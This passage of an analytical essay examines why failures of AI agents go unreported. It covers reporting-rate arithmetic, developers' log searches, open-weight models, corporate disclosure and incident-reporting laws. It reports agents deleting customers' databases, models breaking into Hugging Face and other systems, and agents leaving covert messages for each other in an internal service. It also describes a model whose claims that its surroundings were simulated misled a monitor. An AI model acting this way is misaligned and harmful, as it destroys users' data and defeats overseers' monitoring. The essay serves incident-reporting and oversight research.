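The same calculation shows how much reassurance to take from an absence of reports. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has a certain fault, and that 2% of failures are reported. If the fault would have caused 200 failures by now, an empty record should lower that estimate to less than 2%. If it would have caused only 20, the estimate should fall only to about 40%. An engineer who is as reassured in the second case as in the first will feel much safer than the evidence justifies.

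A record can show that a failure exists and still mislead people about how common or serious it is. If there are 200 failures and 2% are reported, the expected number of reports is four, but anything from one to eight would be unsurprising. Even someone who knew the exact reporting rate could therefore estimate the true number of failures at anywhere from 50 to 400. Suppose also that ten of the 200 failures caused permanent data loss, while the victims of the others got their data back. The chance that any of those ten is reported is 18%, so readers would probably know that the agent deletes data but believe that the data can always be recovered.

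The chance of getting a warning depends heavily on the assumption that failures are reported independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group has no way to report failures, and a 50% chance that its members report 4% of them. The average reporting rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one report from 200 failures falls from 98% to about 50%. People who share a language, an employer or a confidentiality clause often have the same reasons for not reporting, so their failures are more likely to go unreported together.

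A single report may also fail to convince anyone, since readers can attribute it to a careless user or a faked screenshot. If it takes three reports to convince people, 200 failures give about a 76% chance of a warning, and 20 failures give less than a 1% chance.

A low reporting rate hides the existence of a failure mainly when the failure is rare or happens only to people who seldom report. In a much wider range of cases, it distorts estimates of how common and how severe failures are.

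### File deletion, and a fault in one language

File deletion is a well-known failure of coding agents. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the databases of SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and all three owners described their losses in public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found further cases in which agents removed users' files, corrupted code or destroyed the settings that a company's servers depended on. If a bookkeeper loses client files to an agent and tells nobody, the loss is real, but others already had good reason to expect such losses.

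The bookkeeper's silence may hide how such losses end. The owners of those three databases all recovered their data, sometimes from copies they did not know existed. If people who never recover their files also never post about it, the public record makes deletions look easier to recover from than they are. The record isn't entirely one-sided, since it includes the Google agent that erased a drive with years of photographs and client work. But nobody could use it to estimate what share of deletions are permanent.

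A fault may appear in only one language. Language models break text into small pieces, and text in a low-resource language usually breaks into more pieces than the same text in English. Suppose an agent loses its user's instructions once a conversation exceeds a certain number of pieces. An Amharic speaker might reach that limit after 20 messages and an English speaker after 60. If Amharic speakers give the agent 40,000 long tasks in a year and it loses an instruction in one out of 2,000, there will be 20 failures. If users report 2% of failures, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the 20 will be reported.

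In this example, the silence would also harm English speakers, because reports of the Amharic failures would have given everybody an early warning. Without it, English speakers would run into the same fault a year or two later, as they began to give the agent longer tasks, perhaps with more at stake.

Outsiders would learn less from other faults of this kind. For example, on an old phone with a small screen, the window in which an agent asks for permission might hide the button for refusing. Owners of new phones would learn little from a report of this fault, but it would be useful to owners of old phones, because the same fault could cost them much more once the agent can send mobile payments. Whether a missing report is a missing warning therefore depends partly on who might suffer the larger failure.

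These examples are hypothetical, but agents' behaviour does vary with language. Testers in the joint government exercise found that agents stopped for confirmation less often in Korean than in English, and they found this without a complaint from any user. Testing can often replace reports. The exercise used 156 test tasks in each language, enough to give a failure that occurs in one task out of 50 about a 96% chance of appearing at least once.

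However, a test can only reveal failures in situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of the behaviour behind its models' intrusions in 2026. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A testing team in London or San Francisco is also unlikely to think of every old phone that people might use.

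Some faults disappear before anyone reports them. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) shows OpenAI models' scores on South Korea's university entrance exam rising from 16 for GPT-3.5 to 75 for GPT-4o and 100 for GPT-5. A 2023 report that ChatGPT misread Korean would have described a problem that OpenAI largely solved within two years. Korean is not a low-resource language, as Microsoft notes, and the exam measures comprehension rather than an agent's readiness to stop and ask. Still, the result is a reason to expect that some unreported warnings would have lost much of their value anyway.

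### What developers can find in their own logs

An AI company could reply that it does not need reports. If an agent runs on the company's servers, the company can record what the agent did for an Ethiopian trader just as it can for an American bank. A failure that never reaches a newspaper or a database may still be in the company's logs, and the company is best placed to understand it.

A search of logs can find intrusions that the victims missed. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. The two victims it was able to reach had noticed nothing. No public database could have recorded those intrusions, and a law requiring victims to report them would not have helped, because the victims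 had not detected them.

The search was also incomplete, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and in those records they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to read. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

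That is a strong reply to the worry about missing reports. The four incidents occurred in only seven runs, and hardly any member of the public could have known about them. But the evidence from January had been in the logs for about seven months, and Anthropic began its review only after a competitor published an account of its own failure, which showed Anthropic what to look for.

Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests closely but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Tests by outside partners were the largest gap. The chance that a sample includes a bad run is calculated in the same way as the chance that someone reports one. If a company reads one run in 100, it has about a 6% chance of including at least one of six bad runs. If it reads one in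 ten, the chance is 47%.

OpenAI saw some of the evidence but did not understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline that begins on 12 May. During a training run, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for each other in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that the agents should not have had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to the agents' message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

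In early July the agents' activity brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board, but the people leading the response did not realize that agents had been communicating through it. The agents made a new board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems within days. Hugging Face publicly announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected its own models to that intrusion on 20 July, four days after the announcement and a day after another internal alert.

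OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The messages in May were already a warning signal by the definition used here, because they should have led people to think something worse was more likely. They were in the records of one of the world's best-funded AI companies, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

These searches also covered the companies' own tests and training, which are easier to check than customers' work. A model that should have had no internet access leaves an obvious trace when it contacts a real web address. But when an agent deletes a shopkeeper's folder, the command in the log may look exactly like one the shopkeeper wanted. The company would have to infer the mistake from what the shopkeeper wrote next, and a shopkeeper who gives up may write nothing.

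### What the logs leave out

Much of the harm happens after the transcript ends. The log of the PocketOS deletion would show a command to delete a storage volume, but not the customers waiting at rental counters on Saturday. If a chatbot user in crisis stops replying, the company cannot tell from the log whether the person went to bed, found help or died. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the July incidents. One monitor would have flagged the intrusion by the internal research model, but probably only because the model recognised the harm and described it. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard for the monitor to detect from the transcript alone.

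A company also cannot search records that were never kept, and some business customers arrange for the provider to delete their data at once or never store it. Deployers can face similar restrictions on their own records. In *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), practitioners who turn machine-learning prototypes into products explain that privacy and security rules sometimes prevent them from monitoring predictions or keeping an audit trail. These restrictions protect confidential information, and most patients would not want a hospital to give up that protection for better incident data. But the restrictions probably affect banks and hospitals more than corner shops, so some of the missing warnings come from large, well-resourced organisations.

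Where records do exist, software has to read most of them, and a model's written reasoning can mislead that software. While attacking real systems, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in the same tests, but the company built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

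Monitors may also work less well in some languages, as the joint tests suggested for Kiswahili, but even a weak monitor can be far better than relying on the public. A monitor that read every conversation but recognised only 40% of an agent's failures in Kiswahili would almost certainly catch at least one failure out of 20. Public reporting at a rate of 2% would have a 33% chance of doing so. This comparison again assumes that each failure is caught or missed independently, and the Mythos 5 case is a reason to doubt that. A monitor that accepts one false claim about a simulation will tend to accept the next, and a monitor that misunderstands a Kiswahili idiom will misunderstand it every time, so it could miss all 20 failures for the same reason.

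Despite these limits, most of the objection holds for agents that run on a provider's servers, as long as the provider keeps the records and knows what to search for. The limits don't apply to agents that run elsewhere.

### Models outside the developer's view

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that once developers release such a model, they can no longer observe how people use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that these models are often modified and redistributed several times, in more than one country, so even researchers struggle to track where they go and what they do. If one of them deletes a clinic's records, its original developer has no log to search.

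Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open-weight models, though the framework describes other dangers frankly. But evidence of control failures in downloaded models would be unusually hard to collect, for the reason they themselves give, so their finding is less reassuring than the same finding would be about a model whose developer had searched every log.

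This blind spot could be large. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use. But much of that use leaves logs, because many customers reach open-weight models through a hosting company, which can record what the model does even though its developer cannot. One such route is a gateway run by the software company Vercel, which passes customers' requests to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the text passing through the gateway rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June.

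Whether the blind spot falls on weaker groups depends on who relies on these models, and the evidence on firm size is mixed. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half of them used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Among professional developers who used closed models, 54% at small businesses ran them in finished products, compared with 73% at large enterprises. For open models, the figure was between 53% and 57% at every company size.

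Large firms favour closed models more strongly in the products they release, while small firms put open and closed models into use at about the same rate. This tentatively suggests that a somewhat larger share of small firms' AI products may run on open models, but the published figures do not show how many firms of each size use open models at all. Some large firms do use them. According to Constellation Research, about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway had an open-weight model in production in June.

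Older data also support this. INSEAD Knowledge's *Decoding AI Adoption* describes an analysis of developers who had copied the code of leading open-weight models from GitHub. Start-ups accounted for the largest share in every region except North America, where companies with more than 10,000 employees did. Start-ups are often small, but they usually have more technical skill than a bakery or a repair shop.

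The regions where open models are most widely used are not the poorest. In the SlashData survey, 89% of developers in Greater China and in East Asia used open models, compared with 70% in Western Europe (UC Today, *Mozilla Report*). *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found a similar pattern in science after searching 21 million articles for papers that used language models in the research. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one in the first half of 2026. Authors at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing one, after adjusting for date and field.

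Nearly all of that difference came from Chinese models. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely than the rest to use non-Chinese open-weight models. Scientists seem to choose models that are good, cheap and familiar where they work, and nothing in the study suggests that poverty drives the choice. The study covers published research, so it provides little evidence about traders or clinics.

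AI failures in Africa may be logged even where people use DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI system. Microsoft estimates that people there use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Republic World (2026) puts its market share in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger at between 11% and 14%. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, but Microsoft attributes much of its popularity to a free chatbot. Conversations with that chatbot take place on DeepSeek's own servers, so the company could search them much as Anthropic searched its transcripts. The logs would exist, though foreign researchers or regulators may find them harder to examine.

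People with little money also cannot easily run the most capable open-weight models themselves. Tse and colleagues note that serving the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. A four-person firm will usually rent access to such a model or run a much smaller one. So when an agent with wide access to important systems runs where no provider can see it, its operator is more likely to be a well-equipped company than a low-resource user.

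The overlap with weaker groups is clearest where somebody adapts a model for people the large providers serve badly. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of open weights, since a local team can train a model further on a low-resource language and run it where the internet connection is poor. They also report that such training can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new data are harmless. A farming cooperative in Ethiopia might adapt a model to Amharic, install it on a few hundred phones and never learn that the new version ignores an instruction to wait for approval. The fault would exist only in the cooperative's version. The original developer would have no record of it, testers abroad would have no reason to look for it, and only the farmers could report it.

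## Whether reports lead to changes, and who can make them

Suppose the Ethiopian cooperative notices that its adapted model ignores instructions to wait for approval, and one of the farmers reports the fault. The report prevents a larger failure only if it reaches someone who can change the software and has a reason to do so. The team that adapted the model may be the only people who can change it. If a product runs on a company's servers, the provider can change it, and a regulator, a court or bad publicity can push a reluctant provider to act.

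Some reports do lead to changes. Replit separated its customers' development and production databases after Jason Lemkin complained, and Railway added a delay to the route an agent had used to delete PocketOS's data. But both complaints came from founders with large audiences, and the last premise has to hold for people without a large audience.

### Responses in the news

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from the three public incident databases and used one news article for each. A language model listed every response the article described, such as an investigation, a lawsuit or a withdrawn feature. It found at least one response in 6,902 articles, or 71%. The model then sorted the responses into 32 types, with up to five per entry.

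About a third of the 6,893 classified entries mentioned an investigation. Depending on the database, between 34% and 45% mentioned action by a court, the police or a regulator, and between 20% and 25% mentioned a restriction on the AI system, such as disabling a feature. Outright denial made up about 1% of all the labels.

The 71% figure is weak evidence of how often a failure leads to a repair. A lawsuit or an investigation changes nothing by itself, and the researchers did not check whether companies did what they promised. The sample also contains only incidents that reached the news, where a company has the most reason to respond. But the figure may also miss some repairs, because companies make many engineering fixes without announcing them, and the one article used for each incident was usually the first linked to it, so it may have appeared before anyone had time to act. Denial is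 probably also more common than 1%, because a company that stays silent rarely gives a reporter anything to write about.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a smaller study, found few legal actions or corrective measures among 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. This is a bleaker result than Popchanovska and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because they also counted apologies, warnings and announced plans.

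The 32 types describe the response and who made it, so the results cannot show whether a company responds faster to a bank than to a bakery. In a check of 100 articles, 87% of the responses the model had listed matched the source. Comparing countries with the same data would be risky because the mistakes found in that check were concentrated in non-English articles.

### What companies tell their investors

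Companies listed in the United States must disclose in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to see which AI harms companies acknowledge. They collected 9,001 incidents from the same three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and had language models sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company that supplied or used the AI system had filed reports both before and after.

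In half of those incidents, the company did not mention the relevant type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not already disclosed that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the gap. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings had warned about. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and the filings contained no comparable warning.

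A deleted database would normally count as a system failure, the type of incident that companies disclose most. Companies left out 61% of system failures in 2016–19 and 19% in 2024–26. This counts against the idea that companies hide technical failures in general, although a general sentence about AI making mistakes could be enough for an incident to count as disclosed. In the category for AI safety and system limitations, the relevant passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents named only the company itself as a victim.

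The researchers also found that companies left out the relevant risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. These figures compare concentrated harm with widely spread harm. They don't show whether companies treated rich and poor victims differently, because a global bank and a four-person firm both count as organisations.

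Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. If they are right, harms to small customers are less likely to be disclosed, because a contract that caps a claim at $100 also removes most of the financial risk that investors would want to hear about. Harms to large customers may also go undisclosed when the company responsible is very big. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of its 72, and the researchers think a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies that big. A loss of $50,000 at a small customer or $5 million at a large one would not matter to Amazon's shareholders.

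The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies. That may change, because Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, according to a caption in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

Publicity can change what companies do even when the people harmed have little power over them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The first audit, in 2018, named three companies and published their error rates, which were highest for darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test, all three had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Two companies that the first audit had not named did much worse. No victim had to complain, because the researchers looked for the problem themselves and published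 error rates that the companies could reduce.

### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook received warnings from a country it served badly and acted too late. That makes the case relevant even though most of the harm was misuse, with people writing the posts that incited violence.

Reuters reported in 2018 that researchers and activists had been warning Facebook about hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, since 2013. One of them told staff at its headquarters in 2015 that the platform could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. In early 2015, only two people who spoke Burmese were reviewing posts for the company. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Facebook conceded in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.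 By then it had hired about 100 Burmese speakers.

By the time of the violence in Ethiopia, Facebook could no longer claim inexperience. In internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021, staff warned that armed groups there were using Facebook to incite violence and that existing measures were not enough. In November 2021, gunmen killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, after Facebook posts had attacked him and named his workplace. His son says that he reported the posts before the killing, and that Facebook told him eight days afterward that one of them broke its rules. The son is among the claimants in the case that Kenya's High Court agreed to hear in 2025.

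In both countries the information was specific and reached Facebook in time to be useful. The company lacked people who could read the posts, and it apparently didn't have a strong enough reason to hire them. Nobody can say how many lives faster moderation would have saved, since the army in Myanmar did not need Facebook to carry out its campaign. Both cases also became famous because they ended terribly, while a warning that a company heeds produces no scandal to draw attention to it. The two cases therefore show that a visible warning can fail, but not how often.

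A warning about an agent may take less work to act on than one about content moderation. Moderating posts in Burmese requires Burmese speakers for as long as people keep posting. If an agent loses instructions in long Amharic conversations, the provider might fix it with one change to how the agent handles memory, though someone there would still have to read the Amharic complaint or trust a translation of it.

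### Who must report

The law can require companies to report incidents even when they have no reason of their own to do so. The European Union's AI Act imposes two such duties. One, Article 55, has applied since August 2025 and covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

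*Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred, normally within 15 days. This duty formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 probably applies to few systems. Some reports will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly where a company builds a high-risk system on its own model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

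California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which take an enormous amount of computing power to train. These developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law separately covers catastrophes, which start at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. California uses similar thresholds but also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Illinois has since passed its own law on frontier models and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating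 the Frontier* (2026).

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of these thresholds. California officials said it did not meet their threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the EU's rules covered the incident but may not cover future ones. If an intrusion into a major technology platform falls below California's threshold, an ordinary firm's loss of a database would also fall below it.

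The newest American duty to disclose AI incidents followed one that affected the government itself. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice version of the form failed to load. Officials processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Hoefer says that a White House task force then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and within days put an official in charge of designing the process. The case is weak evidence that failures get a quick response when the victim is powerful, because it came after months of news about models breaking into other organisations, and the government may have been ready to act anyway.

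### A lost database in Nairobi

The table shows whether each rule would lead to a report in a hypothetical case. A six-person freight company in Nairobi uses a coding agent that an American company built on its own frontier model. The agent wipes the freight company's customer records, and no backup survives.

| Rule | Who must report | Would this loss lead to a report? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Only if the provider hears of the loss and considers it serious |
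| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | No: a coding agent is not normally high-risk, and the loss happened outside the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | No: nobody died or suffered an injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | No, for the same reason |
| White House instruction | AI developers | Unclear, since officials are still designing the process |

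Article 55 comes closest because, unlike Article 73, its wording does not limit the duty to incidents in a member state. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarises draft guidance on Article 73, under which serious harm to property can count as a serious incident. It is debatable whether a small firm's data is property and whether losing it is serious enough. The provider would be the first to judge this, and it might know only that an agent had run a delete command.

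The result would be different if the firm were in Lyon, but because of an older law, the EU's data protection rules. These treat the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, which the firm would normally have to report to a national authority within 72 hours unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm would have to file the report while still dealing with the crisis, and the authority would probably record a data breach without identifying an AI failure.

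The Nairobi firm can also report the loss voluntarily, for example to the AI Incident Database. California must let members of the public report critical safety incidents, according to Sidley's copy of the bill, but this loss would not qualify as one. The EU's AI Office can act on a complaint, but the complaint must allege that someone broke the AI Act. Most likely the firm would write to the provider's support desk, and the case would end there.

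The public might never learn of a loss, even one that met every reporting threshold. New York and California exempt the reports from their public records laws. According to CalMatters (2025), California legislators and the governor can see that state's reports, possibly with parts removed. EU reports also go to authorities, not the public. Some secrecy is justified because attackers could use a detailed report to repeat an intrusion. But another small firm using the same agent would learn nothing from a confidential report unless the authority or the provider acted on it.

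The reports would also reveal little about who bears the losses. California's statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the developer to state who suffered the loss, how large the victim was or where the loss occurred.

### Proposals, and the filters they would open

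Researchers have proposed ways to catch failures that these laws miss. Each proposal would let more failures through at least one of the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe (detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope).

In 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment that includes effects on people, alongside technical performance, among the things to monitor. Such monitoring would mainly help warnings pass the detection filter, and the attribution filter too if it links the harm to what the system did. For example, a provider could flag every case in which a user tries to restore files within an hour of an agent deleting them. This would detect the Nairobi loss even if nobody complained, but it would not work for models that people run on their own machines. Matias and Zhang want independent incident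 reporting for those systems. They cite University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated in June 2026 that openly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

In 2025, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and identified seven design choices, including who submits reports, whether reporters can remain anonymous, whether near misses count and what happens after a report arrives. Anonymity would let more reports through the disclosure filter, and counting near misses would widen the scope. The six filters end once a database has accepted the record, so they don't cover what happens after a report arrives, which is the step that failed at Facebook.

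Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop argued in 2024 that governments should lead the monitoring of released systems and connect data on how people use AI with data on incidents. More incidents would then be recorded, because an authority would no longer depend on volunteers reading the news, and the usage data would supply the missing figures on exposure. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's two duties currently go to different authorities, and that nobody has a mandate to combine them.

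McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises governments to begin with security incidents, because governments already know how to collect reports of these and companies object less. This is politically sensible, but it suits some victims better than others. An intrusion at a bank is a security incident, but an agent deleting a shopkeeper's files with the shopkeeper's own permissions probably is not. A programme that never expanded beyond security incidents would therefore exclude many of the losses that small firms suffer. H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress, would define incidents more broadly, including accidents and failures.

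Iradukunda, a researcher at the ILINA Program, proposes support for local researchers, journalists and civil society groups in Africa, along with national monitoring by governments. Local observers could recognise failures that foreign volunteers would miss, so more failures would get through the attribution and capture filters. She also wants countries to share their findings through the international network of AI testing bodies, because a model that fails in one region may well fail elsewhere. Her main examples concern terrorists and people who use African languages to evade safeguards, so they support her argument more strongly for misuse than for control failures. Capable local observers were not enough in Myanmar, so a local monitoring body would also need a named contact at each large provider, and preferably a deadline for the provider to reply.

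Complaint channels in more languages would let more people report failures. They are much cheaper than in 2015, because a provider can now translate a complaint from Amharic in seconds. The translation has to be good enough to distinguish "it deleted my file" from "I deleted my file".

All of these proposals still depend on somebody noticing a failure or looking in the right place. Without waiting for complaints, interviewers could ask a random sample of firms whether any files had disappeared or changed unexpectedly while software was working for them. Owners would not need to know that an AI agent was to blame. This would bypass the attribution, disclosure and capture filters, but not the detection filter, since nobody can report a loss they have not noticed. The United States has surveyed crime victims this way since the 1970s, and in recent years people have said that they reported fewer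 than half of violent crimes to the police. A survey about AI could measure the reporting rate directly by asking victims whether they had told anyone.

The difficulty is the number of interviews. If 1% of large firms that use agents and 2% of small ones lose data in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 agent-using firms of each size to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In early 2025 only about 1% of British businesses used agents, so finding 2,300 small firms that do would take about 230,000 interviews, or 23,000 if use had risen to 10%. Providers could make this far cheaper by letting independent researchers draw a sample from their customer lists. Bystanders such as the car rental firms would not be on those lists, so researchers would still need to survey the general public to find them.

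### Cost, false reports and privacy

Reporting costs money, and a duty that Anthropic could meet with a small team might overwhelm a start-up. This is one reason the American laws apply only to frontier developers. A lighter duty could use records that companies already keep. McGregor notes that many collect user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes as incident reports. A provider could count the tickets that mention lost data and publish the totals by country and customer size.

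An open channel would also attract mistaken and malicious reports. Suppose it receives 10,000 complaints, of which 300 describe real control failures. If screening software keeps 90% of the real cases and 10% of the others, staff have a manageable 1,240 complaints to read, and more than a fifth of them are real. But if the software keeps only 40% of the real cases in Kiswahili, it discards most of the warnings the channel was supposed to collect in that language. Staff would need to read a random sample of the rejected complaints in every language to discover this.

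Privacy is a stronger objection for some victims than for others. A clinic's report could expose its patients, and in a small country even the date and type of business might identify the victim. A public record can include only the product, the action, the type of harm and a broad region. Investigators who need the full conversation log can ask for it under confidentiality rules. The public record will lack some useful detail, but for a clinic that seems justified.

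It also seems unfair to make a firm that has just lost its records fill in a form for everyone else's benefit. The provider should do most of the reporting, because it knows which model ran and can often retrieve the log. The firm would then only need to add what isn't in the log, such as whether it recovered the records and how the loss affected its business.

Liability is harder to deal with. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor argues that if a company writes honest accounts of the harm its AI causes, people who sue it may use them as evidence, and he favours a blameless system like the one in aviation. American pilots can report mistakes to a NASA programme that removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report.

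However, blameless reporting could leave the victims of AI failures worse off. If PocketOS had lost its data for good, it would have needed evidence from its suppliers, and a rule that kept every account of the failure out of court would have further weakened its position. American patient safety law offers a compromise: it protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for safety organisations but leaves the original medical records available to the courts. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a provider's report on why its agent deleted the data, but the customer could still obtain the log of what the agent did.
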